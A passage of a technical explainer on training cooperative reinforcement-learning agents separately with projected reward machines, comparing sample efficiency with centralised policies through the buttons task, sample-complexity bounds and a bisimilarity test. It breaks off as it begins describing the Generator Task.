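# Decentralised training of reinforcement-learning agents that each observe only some events, and its sample efficiency against a centralised policy

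## Agents that see different events, and three ways to train them

In decentralised training, each reinforcement-learning agent in a team learns its own behaviour from its own observations and rewards, with no shared learner. The main alternative is a centralised policy, which takes in every agent's situation and chooses actions for all of them. The choice arises in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents pursue one goal and often none of them can observe everything relevant to it. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that needs a drone to bring down items from high shelves.

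### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step it is in some state s, takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward r. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function and a discount factor γ. The discount factor is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less, so a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. The aim is to find a policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses a γ of 0.9 in its experiments,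 so a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 now.

The word "Markov" refers to the model's one strong assumption, that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

Tabular Q-learning finds a good policy without knowing the transition probabilities in advance. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action. The entry estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the update after each step as

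Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate.

Suppose every entry starts at zero, α is 0.8 (the value Neary and colleagues use), and the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching a goal and 0 before that. The first arrival raises the entry for the final step to 0.8. The entry for the step before it stays at zero until the agent passes that way again, when it rises to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.576. The effect of the reward thus spreads backwards through the table one visit at a time. For a single agent that observes the full state, Q-learning converges to the correct values so long as the agent explores enough and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Convergence alone does not determine how many steps are needed. A learner is more sample-efficient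 if it needs fewer steps of interaction with the environment to reach a given performance.

### Several agents, one reward

The usual extension to a team is the cooperative Markov game. It has N agents, and agent i has a set of local states Sᵢ and a set of actions Aᵢ. A joint state lists one local state for each agent, so the joint state space is S₁ × … × S_N. A joint action lists one action for each agent. The probability of each next joint state depends on the current joint state and joint action, so an agent's next local state may depend on what its teammates do. All the agents receive the same reward. A team policy maps each joint state to a joint action, or to probabilities over joint actions.

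This definition leaves open who computes the team policy and who can observe the joint state. Both questions are easier to discuss with a concrete task.

### The buttons task

Neary and colleagues set three agents on a grid of ten cells by ten. Each agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. Movement is slightly unreliable: an agent that tries to move has a 2 per cent chance of slipping to an adjacent cell instead. (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same domain with a slip probability of 0.2, ten times as high.)

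The team succeeds when agent 1 reaches a goal cell. A red region blocks agent 1, a yellow region blocks agent 2 and a green region blocks agent 3. Each region opens only after an agent presses the button of its colour. A single agent can press the yellow or green button, but the red button works only while two agents occupy it. The team must therefore act in a fixed order. Agent 1 presses yellow, which lets agent 2 through to the green button. Agent 2 presses green, which frees agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 then stand on the red button together, and agent 1 can cross the red region to the goal.

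An event, in this literature, is a named high-level occurrence that matters to the task. The buttons task has eight. Each agent has a local event set, the events that it can observe:

| Event | What happens | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | A press of the yellow button | observes | observes | |
| Green | A press of the green button | | observes | observes |
| On2 | Agent 2 is on the red button | | observes | |
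| Off2 | Agent 2 is off the red button | | observes | |
| On3 | Agent 3 is on the red button | | | observes |
| Off3 | Agent 3 is off the red button | | | observes |
| Red | Agents 2 and 3 press the red button together | observes | observes | observes |
| Goal | Agent 1 reaches the goal cell | observes | | |

Each agent's set contains the events it needs for its own part of the task. Agent 1 has to press the yellow button, learn that the red region has opened, and walk to the goal. Its set omits Green, because for Agent 1 the green button is only an intermediate step towards the red one. It also omits the events of its teammates stepping on and off the red button. Agent 3's set omits Yellow, because Green is what opens its path. Yellow, Green and Red each belong to more than one set, which makes them shared events. Neary and colleagues require every event to belong to at least one agent's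 set.

Local event sets limit what each agent knows about the task's progress. Each agent also observes only its own position on the grid, not the positions of the other two agents.

### A machine that reads events and pays rewards

A list of events does not yet say which orders of events count as success. For that Neary and colleagues use a reward machine, a device that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018 for single agents. It is a finite automaton that reads events, tracks progress through a task and gives out rewards. Formally it consists of

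- a finite set U of states, with an initial state u_I;
- a set Σ of events;
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and an event and returns the next state;
- an output function σ, which assigns a reward to each move from one state to another;
- a set F of final states, which mark the task as complete.

This line of work uses simple machines that give a reward of 1 for a move into a final state and 0 for every other move. The transition function is partial, meaning that it is undefined for many pairs of state and event. Corazza and colleagues specify that in those cases the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0.

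The machine for the buttons task has eight states, u_I and u₁ to u₇, and only u₇ is final. Yellow moves it from u_I to u₁, and Green from u₁ to u₂. States u₂ to u₅ form a diamond because agents 2 and 3 may arrive at the red button in either order. On2 moves the machine from u₂ to u₃, On3 moves it from u₂ to u₄, and the other agent's arrival then moves it to u₅. If an agent steps off too early, Off2 or Off3 cancels its arrival. Red moves the machine from u₅ to u₆, and Goal from u₆ to u₇.

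Neary and colleagues give one sequence that completes the task and one that does not. The successful one is Yellow, Green, On2, On3, Red, Goal, and the machine's run on it is

u_I → u₁ → u₂ → u₃ → u₅ → u₆ → u₇

with a reward of 1 on the last move. The failing one is Yellow, Green, On2. It takes the machine from u_I through u₁ and u₂ to u₃ and stops there, with agent 2 waiting on the red button and a total reward of 0. A Goal event inserted after Yellow would not help, since u₁ has no transition for it.

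The labelling function connects this machine to the grid, which consists of positions and moves and contains no events. It takes the state of the environment and the state of the machine, and returns the set of events that occur. For example, when agents 2 and 3 both occupy the red button and the machine is in u₅, it returns Red. Varricchione and colleagues attach labels to transitions instead of states. In their example, the agents start at (1, 0), (5, 0) and (8, 0), and agent 1 moves right while the others stay put. Agent 1 lands on the yellow button at (2, 0), and the label for that transition records that yellow has become true.

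### Why the reward depends on history

The machine gives a reward for Goal only in state u₆, which it reaches after yellow, then green, then the joint press on red. The three agents' positions don't record whether this sequence has happened. For example, agent 1 may be beside the red region while its teammates are near the red button. Agent 1 should walk to the goal if they have already pressed the button, but wait if they haven't, because the way is still blocked. A Q-table indexed only by positions would have to blend these two histories in a single entry, and the Markov assumption behind the update rule would fail.

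The remedy is to treat the pair (s, u) as the state, where s is the environment's state and u is the machine's. When the environment moves to s′, the labelling function outputs the events that move the machine to u′, and the reward is σ(u, u′). The reward doesn't depend on anything earlier, so it is Markovian over the combined space S × U, and Corazza and colleagues note that Q-learning can then find an optimal policy. Varricchione and colleagues define the same product for a team and call it a Markov game with a reward machine. A joint policy in this game takes the joint state and the machine's state as input.

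In practice this amounts to a separate Q-table for each stage of the task. Q-learning with reward machines, also from Toro Icarte and colleagues, updates all of these tables after each move on the grid. It does so by computing the machine's next state and reward as if the move had been made from every other machine state u. The tabular version converges to an optimal policy.

### Who has which information, and when

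Three ways to train a team of agents are common. They differ in the information available during training and during execution, when the agents use what they have learned.

| Arrangement | Information during training | Information during execution |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised policy | The joint state, the joint action and the team's reward | The joint state, which a controller needs at every step |
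| Centralised training with decentralised execution | Anything from the whole team | Each agent's own observations |
| Decentralised training | Each agent's own observations and rewards | Each agent's own observations |

A *centralised policy* treats the team as one large agent. The Q-learning update is the same, except that s is now the joint state and a is the joint action. The buttons task has 125 joint actions. To run the policy on the grid, a controller must receive all three agents' positions at every step and send back three moves. This assumes what Amato describes as fast, free and perfect communication. Each agent's move can then depend on everything the team knows. *MARLEM* (2026), a simulation framework for local energy markets, treats centralised control as a theoretical upper bound on the team's performance.

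In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the learner may use the global state, the actions of all agents and even their internal memory during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common form in which a critic, a function that estimates how good a situation is for the team, takes this joint information as input and helps to improve each agent's policy. The policy takes only the agent's own observation, and the critic is not used during execution. In the buttons task, such a critic could use all three positions to judge a move by agent 1, while agent 1 would choose the move from its own position and the events it observes. Amato calls this arrangement the most common of the three. It requires a separate training phase in which the whole team's information can be collected, for example in a simulator.

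*Decentralised training* skips that phase. Agent 1 learns from its own position, from Yellow, Red and Goal, and from its own rewards, and the positions of agents 2 and 3 never enter its table. Any single-agent method will work, since each agent runs its own copy. The agents may learn side by side in the shared environment, where each one's teammates keep changing their behaviour as they learn, or each may train without its teammates present. Neary and colleagues' method, decentralised Q-learning with projected reward machines (DQPRM), trains each agent alone, with rewards from a reduced version of the team's machine. When the agents later act as a team, they still have to confirm shared events with one another.

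Corazza and colleagues, who build on DQPRM, name sample efficiency as the main benefit of training each agent independently, because a centralised policy's state space grows exponentially with the number of agents. They also cite privacy, since separate training limits the knowledge that agents share. They add that a centralised policy may be infeasible when agents have different capabilities or limited communication.

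## How the joint state space grows with the number of agents

The grid in the buttons task has 100 cells, so three agents can occupy 100³, or one million, joint positions if we ignore the walls. Each agent has five moves, which gives 125 joint actions. A centralised Q-table therefore needs 125 million entries for each state of the reward machine, or one billion for all eight states. Neary and colleagues put the size of a three-agent centralised policy at about two billion values. They don't show their calculation, but the two figures agree in order of magnitude.

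An agent with its own table needs entries only for its own position and move, so 100 positions and 5 moves require 500 entries per machine state. Three agents need 1,500 entries per machine state in total, or 12,000 across all eight machine states. The actual number is lower because DQPRM gives each agent a reduced machine with fewer states.

| Number of agents | Entries per machine state, one joint table | Entries per machine state, separate tables |
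|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 125 million | 1,500 |
| 10 | about 10²⁷ | 5,000 |

Each additional agent multiplies the size of the joint table by 500 and adds 500 entries to the separate tables. Neary and colleagues also ran a task in which ten agents must meet before they go on to separate goals.

The reward machine can also grow with the number of agents. The diamond in the buttons machine takes four states to record the arrivals of two agents. A machine that recorded ten arrivals in the same way would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states for that stage alone. A single agent's machine would need two states, "not there yet" and "there".

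### From table entries to samples

A large table of joint states takes a lot of storage, but the case for decentralised training is mostly about sample efficiency. Making that case from the size of the table requires a theorem that relates it to the number of samples needed for training.

Theorists usually begin with a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any pair of state and action the learner asks about. This removes the difficulty of reaching a pair and leaves only the question of how many draws the learner needs. Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected discounted reward, from every starting state, is within ε of the best possible. The learner may fail with a small probability δ. Up to a constant factor, the number of samples it needs in the worst case is

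SA · log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, gave this expression for the number of samples needed to estimate the optimal Q-values. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved that the same number of samples is enough to find an ε-optimal policy at any meaningful accuracy. After finding gaps in a 2013 proof, they also proved a matching lower bound for learners that fix in advance how often they sample each state-action pair.

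The number of samples is therefore proportional to the size of the table, apart from a logarithmic factor. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring the constant factor, each pair needs 100,000 samples times the logarithm. One agent with 500 pairs needs about 460 million samples, and three agents need about 1.4 billion in total. The joint table for three agents needs about 270 trillion, or about 200,000 times as many. The shortfalls of three separately trained agents can add up, so each may have to learn to within ε/3, which multiplies its samples by nine. Even then, the joint table needs more than 20,000 times as many samples as the three agents combined.

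The formula describes the hardest problem of a given size. The buttons task is far easier because agents nearly always move where they intend on the grid. The totals are therefore not forecasts for this task, and the ratio between them is more informative than either one.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove the lower bound with a family of nearly identical problems. Each problem has S − 1 states that give a reward of 1 per step and one dead end that gives none. In a rewarding state, every action either keeps the agent where it is or drops it into the dead end, and one action is slightly safer than the rest. In the base problem, the same action is safer in every rewarding state. Each of the other problems changes the safer action in exactly one state, which gives (S − 1)(A − 1) possible changes. Samples from other states carry no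 information about the change, so the learner has to test the actions of every state.

The same construction explains the exponents in the formula. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, an ordinary action keeps the agent in the same state with probability 0.963, and the safer action does so with probability 0.967. A learner must sample one state-action pair about 1,850 times just to reduce the standard error of its estimate to the size of that gap. In general, the gap is proportional to (1 − γ)²ε, and the variance is roughly the chance of leaving the state, which is proportional to 1 − γ. The number of samples needed is roughly the variance divided by the square of the gap, so it scales as 1/((1 − γ)³ε²).

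For a team, each state in this argument is a joint position. The definition of a Markov game allows agent 1's usual move to fail only when agent 2 is at (7, 7) and agent 3 is at (1, 9). A learner that must work in every Markov game therefore has to check a million joint positions.

Agents on a real grid need more samples than the formula suggests, because they can sample only the state-action pairs on their path. For Q-learning along a single long path, Chen and colleagues give a bound that replaces SA with 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the long-run share of steps spent on the least-visited pair. The two are equal if the agent visits all pairs evenly. Uneven visits hurt a joint table far more than separate ones. If each of three agents moves independently and visits its rarest pair once in 5,000 steps instead of once in 500, their rarest joint pair comes up once in 5,000³ steps, or 125 billion.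 That is a thousand times less often than under even visits, while each agent's own rarest pair comes up only ten times less often.

Ordinary Q-learning needs more samples than the best possible method, by a further factor of 1/(1 − γ). Chen and colleagues link this to the maximum in the update rule, since the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. At γ = 0.9 the factor is ten for both joint and separate tables.

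### The assumptions behind the saving

The counts show that separate tables are smaller, but not that they are sufficient. For that, two things must hold.

The first is independent dynamics: an agent's next state depends only on its own state, its own action and the task progress it can observe. Leaving task progress aside, the joint transition probability is then a product with one factor per agent:

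p(s′ | s, a) = p₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × … × p_N(s_N′ | s_N, a_N)

Corazza and colleagues let each agent's factor of the transition function also depend on the state of that agent's own reduced machine. This dependence is needed to represent the rule that agent 2 can cross the yellow region only after someone has pressed the yellow button. The factorisation fails if two robots cannot stand in the same cell, because each robot's movement then depends on where the other is.

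The second is that the reward splits between the agents. The simplest case is a team reward that is a sum of individual rewards, each of which depends on one agent's state and action. The team's Q-function is then a sum too:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s₁, a₁) + … + Q_N(s_N, a_N)

This follows by induction backwards from the last step, where the Q-value is the reward and so is a sum of single-agent terms. At the step before, the Q-value is the current reward plus the discounted value of the best next joint action. No term in that next value involves two agents, so the best joint action consists of each agent's own best action, and the Q-value is again a sum of single-agent terms. The same argument applies to every earlier step. Each agent can therefore choose the action with the highest value in its own table and ignore the other tables.

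Independent dynamics are not enough if the reward does not also split into a sum of one term per agent. For example, suppose two agents earn a reward whenever they stand in the same cell, whichever cell it is. Neither affects how the other moves, but the quickest way to meet depends on both positions, which separate tables cannot represent. The buttons task falls between this case and a fully separable one. Its reward is not a sum, since the team gets nothing unless every agent does its part, but the agents depend on one another only through shared events. A separate test is needed to determine whether a given reward machine divides in this way.

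### A centralised learner can use the same assumptions

Independent dynamics are a property of the environment, so a centralised learner can exploit them too. Because it observes all three agents at every step, it can record each agent's movement separately and keep three sets of transition estimates instead of one set covering 125 million joint pairs. Each of the three sets has 500 rows, as in separate training.

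The general theory of such learners concerns factored Markov decision processes, in which the state is a list of variables and the next value of each variable depends on only a few of the others. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) uses the standard illustration, a production line on which each machine can be influenced only by its direct neighbours. Ten machines with five possible conditions each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint conditions. But at most 5³ = 125 combinations matter for any one machine, because only its own condition and those of its two neighbours affect it. A team with independent dynamics is the extreme case in which no agent has neighbours.

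Osband and Van Roy measure learning by regret, the total reward a learner loses over T steps compared with an optimal policy. Any algorithm that must work for all Markov decision processes with S states and A actions has regret of at least order √(SAT) on some of them, so it needs on the order of SA steps before its policy is nearly optimal. They prove bounds for two algorithms that are given the factored structure. One draws a plausible model of the environment at the start of each episode and follows the best policy for it. The other picks the most favourable model that is consistent with the data. For m independent components with S states and A actions each, their regret is of order mS√(AT), close to the lower bound of m√(SAT) for that class.

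If we ignore constants, logarithms and a factor for how well connected the environment is, the number of steps that three agents need in the buttons grid scales as (3 × 100)² × 5, or 450,000. For the general learner, the figure is 125 million. With ten agents, the figures are five million and 10²⁷. The first figure grows with the square of the number of agents, and the second grows exponentially.

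The claim of Corazza and colleagues about sample efficiency holds as long as the centralised learner treats every joint state as unrelated to every other. The centralised baseline of Neary and colleagues does this, and they themselves call it naive. The exponential gap in samples disappears when the centralised learner uses the factored structure. DQPRM also assumes independent dynamics, so this comparison doesn't give the centralised learner an unfair advantage. The saving comes from the structure of the problem, and separate training is one way to exploit that structure.

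Separate Q-learning is convenient because it needs only the local tables once someone has divided the task. The methods of Osband and Van Roy require the dependency graph in advance, separate observations of each part of the reward, and a planner to turn a model into a policy.

For tasks of a fixed length H, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the tabular benchmark as SAH³/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and notes that structure reduces the factors S and A but not the dependence on the permitted error ε. Halving ε therefore still takes four times the data, regardless of the number of agents.

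### Samples, planning and memory

The word "intractable" covers three separate costs, and the factored result removes only one of them.

Planning means computing a good policy once the data are in. The usual method, value iteration, takes on the order of a hundred passes over the whole table at γ = 0.9 and the accuracy used above. An ordinary computer can make that many passes over 125 million entries, but no computer can do so over 10²⁷. Osband and Van Roy warn that even when a factored model has a short description, finding its optimal policy may take exponentially long. In the example of two agents that earn a reward for sharing a cell, a centralised learner would quickly have all the data it needed about how each agent moves, but with ten such agents it would have no practical way to pass over the joint table.

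Later work has concentrated on this gap. *Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2020) treats the planner as an oracle that the learner can call, and *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2020) pursues tighter regret bounds. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021) addresses running time under an extra assumption about the form of the value function. Separate training has its clearest advantage when the reward splits between the agents, because planning then splits too and none of these methods is needed.

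Neary and colleagues tested their centralised learner with only two agents because the table for three took up too much memory. At eight bytes per value, its two billion values would occupy 16 gigabytes, and a fourth agent would multiply that by 500. Their experiments therefore do not measure how many samples a centralised learner needs for the three-agent buttons task.

Storage also depends on the type of algorithm. Q-learning stores one number per state-action pair, while a method that first estimates a model may have to store a probability for every pair and every next state. For three agents, that is up to 125 million × 1 million numbers, or 3 × 500 × 100 = 150,000 if the model is factored. Such a method does not necessarily need a matching amount of data. Chen and colleagues show that a learner needs far fewer samples to estimate the value of a policy accurately than to estimate the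 transition probabilities.

### Neural networks instead of tables

Most current work on teams of agents estimates values with a neural network instead of a table. The network takes a description of the state as input, such as the six coordinates of three agents. Its size need not grow with the number of joint positions, and an update for one joint position also changes the estimates for similar ones. Storage is therefore a much weaker argument against centralised learning than it is with a table.

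Function approximation changes the sampling argument, because a network can learn from fewer joint states by relying, in effect, on similar states having similar values. Each problem in Chen and colleagues' family has one hidden exception that violates this assumption, so a network would generalise over the exception and miss it. Function approximation therefore also depends on assumed structure, but the assumption is less explicit than in a factored model and harder to check.

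Two difficulties remain, and the first is choosing a joint action. The Q-learning update takes a maximum over all joint actions, and ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. A common solution in centralised training with decentralised execution is to restrict the form of the team's Q-function so that each agent can find its part of the best joint action alone, as in QMIX (2018). This restriction resembles the sum above and has the same weakness when the value of one agent's action depends on another's.

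The other difficulty is exploration. If the red button covers one cell and two agents wander at random over the whole grid, they stand on it together in about one step in 10,000. For ten agents, this falls to about one step in 10²⁰. A network cannot generalise from a reward that no agent has received. Separate training does not depend on the agents meeting by chance, because each agent only has to find its own way to the meeting place.

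The number of samples that separate training saves is much less certain against neural methods than against tabular ones. Neary and colleagues write that the centralised training behind methods like QMIX can be sample-inefficient, but the evidence they cite is their own two-agent tabular baseline, which is a different kind of learner. They did not try replacing the tables in DQPRM with deep Q-networks, though they point out that this is possible and that others have done it for single agents with reward machines.

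### Steps per agent and steps for the team

A claim about sample efficiency depends on what counts as a sample. In Neary and colleagues' plots of DQPRM's progress, one training step means one step by every agent, so ten agents that train for 100,000 steps make a million moves in total. A step of a centralised learner also moves every agent once, so the two kinds of step are comparable if the measure is the number of moves.

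Sample counts for decentralised and centralised training are not comparable as measures of time in an environment. In the version of DQPRM that Corazza and colleagues describe, N separate episodes run at once, and each agent acts as if the others were absent. With N copies of a simulator, training all the agents takes as long as training one. A laboratory with one physical arena would have to train them in turn, which takes N times as long, while a centralised learner would move all of them through the arena together.

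This factor of N is trivial in a comparison with a full joint table, but it could determine which method is more sample-efficient if the centralised learner uses the factored structure. That learner gets N observations from each team step, one per agent, so when the subtasks take equally long to learn, it needs no more moves than separate training and only a fraction of the arena time. Separate training can recover some of the difference when the subtasks are unequal, because each agent can stop once it has learned its own. If three agents need 20,000, 50,000 and 80,000 steps, training them separately takes 150,000 moves in total, while training them together until the slowest is ready takes 240,000. Identical agents could save more by pooling their data under either arrangement.

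## Dividing a team task by what each agent can observe

Separate tables are enough only if the team's task divides into parts that the agents can each complete from their own observations. To obtain these parts, Neary and colleagues reduce the team's reward machine to the distinctions that each agent can make from its local event set, and call each result a projected reward machine. They then test whether the projected machines together still describe the original task. Both steps need only the team's machine and the event sets, so a designer can run them before any training.

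### Projecting the machine onto one agent

Projection merges states of the team's machine that an agent cannot tell apart. Let Σᵢ be the local event set of agent i. The relation ∼ᵢ is the smallest equivalence relation on the machine's states that meets two conditions:

1. If an event outside Σᵢ leads from u to v, then u ∼ᵢ v.
2. If u ∼ᵢ v, and the same event in Σᵢ leads from u to u′ and from v to v′, then u′ ∼ᵢ v′.

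Condition 1 merges two states when the agent cannot observe the event between them. Condition 2 ensures that each event leads from a merged state to only one successor. The procedure for computing the relation first merges all states linked by unseen events. If one event then leads from a merged state to two different states, the procedure merges those two as well, and it repeats this step until no such case remains.

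In the buttons task, agent 1 cannot see Green, which links u₁ to u₂, or the events On2, Off2, On3 and Off3, which link u₂, u₃, u₄ and u₅. These five states therefore become one. Only u₅ among them has a transition for an event that agent 1 can see, so condition 2 forces no further merging. The projected machine is

{u_I} –Yellow→ {u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄, u₅} –Red→ {u₆} –Goal→ {u₇}

Only agent 1's own part of the task is left. The diamond of states that coordinates agents 2 and 3 has disappeared.

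A merged state is final if it contains a final state of the team's machine, and the projected machine gives a reward of 1 for entering it. Agents 2 and 3 cannot observe Goal, so u₆ and u₇ merge in both of their machines, and both agents finish their tasks at Red, before the team has finished.

Agent 1's machine has four states, agent 2's has five and agent 3's has four, which makes 13 states altogether. The three agents therefore need 6,500 table entries in total, compared with 12,000 if each kept the full machine.

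Earlier work on planning used condition 1 alone. In *Cooperative Tasking for Deterministic Specification Automata*, Karimadini and Lin (2011) merge only the states linked by unseen events. *Fault-tolerant Cooperative Tasking for Multi-agent Systems* (2011) points out that this merging can turn a deterministic automaton into a nondeterministic one, in which the same event may lead to either of two states. A Q-learning agent keeps a separate table for each state of its machine, so the current state must be unambiguous. Condition 2 guarantees this, but it sometimes merges states whose difference matters to the team.

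### Putting the parts back together

To test a division, Neary and colleagues recombine the projected machines into their parallel composition, R₁ ∥ … ∥ R_N, and compare it with the original machine. Each state of the composition is a tuple with one state from each projected machine. The composition starts with every component in its initial state, and it is in a final state when every component is. An event moves each component whose event set contains it and leaves the others unchanged. If any component that shares the event has no transition for it in its current state, the composition has none either.

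Two machines over the same events are bisimilar if their states can form pairs such that

- the two initial states are a pair;
- in every pair, both states are final or neither is;
- if one state of a pair has a transition for some event, so does the other, and the two transitions lead to another pair.

The projected machines of the buttons task have four, five and four states, so their composition has 80 tuples. Only eight of these are reachable, one for each state of the team's machine:

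| Team's state | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Possible next events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_I | {u_I} | {u_I} | {u_I, u₁} | Yellow |
| u₁ | {u₁ to u₅} | {u₁} | {u_I, u₁} | Green |
| u₂ | {u₁ to u₅} | {u₂, u₄} | {u₂, u₃} | On2, On3 |
| u₃ | {u₁ to u₅} | {u₃, u₅} | {u₂, u₃} | Off2, On3 |
| u₄ | {u₁ to u₅} | {u₂, u₄} | {u₄, u₅} | On2, Off3 |
| u₅ | {u₁ to u₅} | {u₃, u₅} | {u₄, u₅} | Off2, Off3, Red |
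| u₆ | {u₆} | {u₆, u₇} | {u₆, u₇} | Goal |
| u₇ | {u₇} | {u₆, u₇} | {u₆, u₇} | none |

In every row, the team's machine and the composition allow the same events. In the row for u₃, for example, agents 1 and 2 both have a transition for Red, but agent 3 does not, because it has not yet arrived. Red is therefore impossible in the composition, as it is in the team's machine. The rows are the pairs the definition requires, so the two machines are bisimilar.

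For most of the task, the three agents can determine the team's state only by combining what they know. The only state common to {u₁ to u₅}, {u₃, u₅} and {u₂, u₃} is u₃.

### What the test guarantees

For a sequence of events ξ, let ξᵢ be the sequence that remains after deleting the events agent i cannot see. Neary and colleagues prove that if the team's machine R is bisimilar to the composition of its projections, then

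R(ξ) = 1 if and only if Rᵢ(ξᵢ) = 1 for every agent i.

The agents complete the team's task exactly when each completes its own. For example, when the team completes the sequence Yellow, Green, On2, On3, Red, Goal, agent 1 observes Yellow, Red, Goal; agent 2 observes Yellow, Green, On2, Red; and agent 3 observes Green, On3, Red. Each of these shorter sequences completes the corresponding projected machine.

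The first of the proof's two steps shows that R and the composition complete on the same sequences. Their initial states are paired, and from paired states, the next event either moves both machines to another pair or has no transition in either. By induction, the machines are in paired states after any sequence that both can read, and in each pair either both states are final or neither is.

The second step shows that the composition completes on ξ exactly when each Rᵢ completes on ξᵢ. Component i changes state only on events in Σᵢ, so it passes through the same states as Rᵢ does on ξᵢ. The result follows because a tuple is final when all its components are.

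The second step assumes that a run fails at the first event for which the machine has no transition. Corazza and colleagues instead let the machine stay in its current state, and under that rule the theorem has exceptions. One is the sequence Yellow, Red, Goal, Green, On2, On3, Red. The first Red is premature and moves agent 1's machine but not its teammates' machines. All three machines still complete, although the team's machine stops at u₆. Synchronisation prevents this during execution, because a shared event counts only if every agent that shares it confirms it.

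Neary and colleagues' version of the theorem also states that when the team fails, every projected machine gives a reward of 0. This is too strong, because only one projected machine has to give 0. For example, after the events Yellow, Green, On2, On3, Red, agents 2 and 3 have finished, but the team has not, because agent 1 is still on its way to the goal. Corazza and colleagues leave this claim out of their version.

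### Leaving out the yellow button

Neary and colleagues use the yellow button to show that event sets need care. Suppose agent 1 can no longer observe Yellow. Its first two merged states then become one, and its machine shrinks to three states:

{u_I, u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄, u₅} –Red→ {u₆} –Goal→ {u₇}

Under this machine, agent 1 only has to wait for Red and then walk to the goal. An agent trained on it has no reason to press the yellow button, but agent 2 can never reach the green button unless agent 1 does so.

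The bisimilarity test does not catch this mistake. Agent 2 still observes Yellow, and its machine still requires Yellow before Green, so the composition accepts the same sequences as before. The fault is in the link between the machine and the grid, because nothing agent 2 observes in the grid reveals whether agent 1 is on the yellow button.

A separate condition on the labelling function, which turns positions into events, does catch it. Neary and colleagues give each agent a local labelling function that takes the agent's own position and the state of its own machine. It returns an event if that event could be happening under some arrangement of the teammates. A shared event occurs only when the local functions of all the agents that share it return it. With the original event sets, agent 2's function returns Yellow at every step from the start, since agent 1 might be on the button. Agent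 1's function returns Yellow only when agent 1 is there, so both functions return Yellow exactly when someone has pressed the button.

Without agent 1's function, Yellow would occur at the first step of every episode. Agent 2 would set off for the green button and find its path still closed. The condition therefore requires every event to be controlled by at least one agent that observes it, so that the event can occur only when that agent is in a suitable local state.

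The opposite omission, where agent 1 keeps Yellow and agent 2 loses it, fails the bisimilarity test because no projected machine then records that Yellow must come before Green. The composition therefore accepts the sequence Green, Yellow, On2, On3, Red, Goal, for which the team's machine gives no reward.

When a task meets both conditions and the agents synchronise on shared events, the theorem applies to what they actually do on the grid. It also limits how far the team's success rate can differ from those of its members. If Vᵢ is the probability that agent i completes its part while the team acts together, and V is the probability that the team succeeds, then

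max{0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)} ≤ V ≤ min{V₁, …, V_N}

If three agents each succeed in 95 per cent of episodes, the team succeeds in 85 to 95 per cent of them. The team's rate is 85 per cent if no two agents ever fail in the same episode, and 95 per cent if all three always fail together.

### The cost of dividing a task

For computing a projection, Neary and colleagues cite an algorithm with a running time of

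O(|U|⁷|Σᵢ|² + |U|⁵|Σᵢ| + |U|⁴)

where |U| is the number of states in the team's machine. For agent 1 in the buttons task, with eight states and three events, this comes to about 19 million steps, ignoring the constant factor. The merging procedure described above needs far fewer. Every merge reduces the number of states by at least one, so eight states allow at most seven merges, and finding each takes one pass through the machine's transitions.

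To check bisimilarity, they suggest building the composition and applying the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which compares two automata in time O(|Σ|(|U| + |U_p|)), where |U_p| is the number of states in the composition. In the buttons task this is 8 × (8 + 80), or 704 steps. But |U_p| is the product of the agents' state counts, so ten agents with five-state machines would have a composition of almost ten million states. The check therefore has the exponential growth that separate training was meant to avoid, although it runs only once.

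The check can avoid most of this growth because all the projections come from the same machine. Any sequence that the team's machine can read takes the composition to the tuple of merged states that contain the team's current state. The check therefore only has to go through the team's reachable states, as in the table above, and compare the events that the team's machine and the composition allow in each. If they differ in any state, the task fails the test. The work still grows with the size of the team's machine, which is a limit when that machine has to record many arrivals separately.

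### A task that fails the test

Corazza and colleagues designed the Generator Task to show that the test can reject a task that separate agents could perform. Two agents must power a generator during a flood. Agent 1 has to close a leaking pipe and unlock a door for agent 2. Agent 2 has to wait for the door and then start the generator. If agent 2 starts the generator before agent 1 has closed the pipe, the team enters an unsafe state and can no longer earn a reward.

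The events are Pipe, Door and Generator. Agent 1 observes Pipe and Door, and agent 2 observes Door and Generator. The team's machine has six states:

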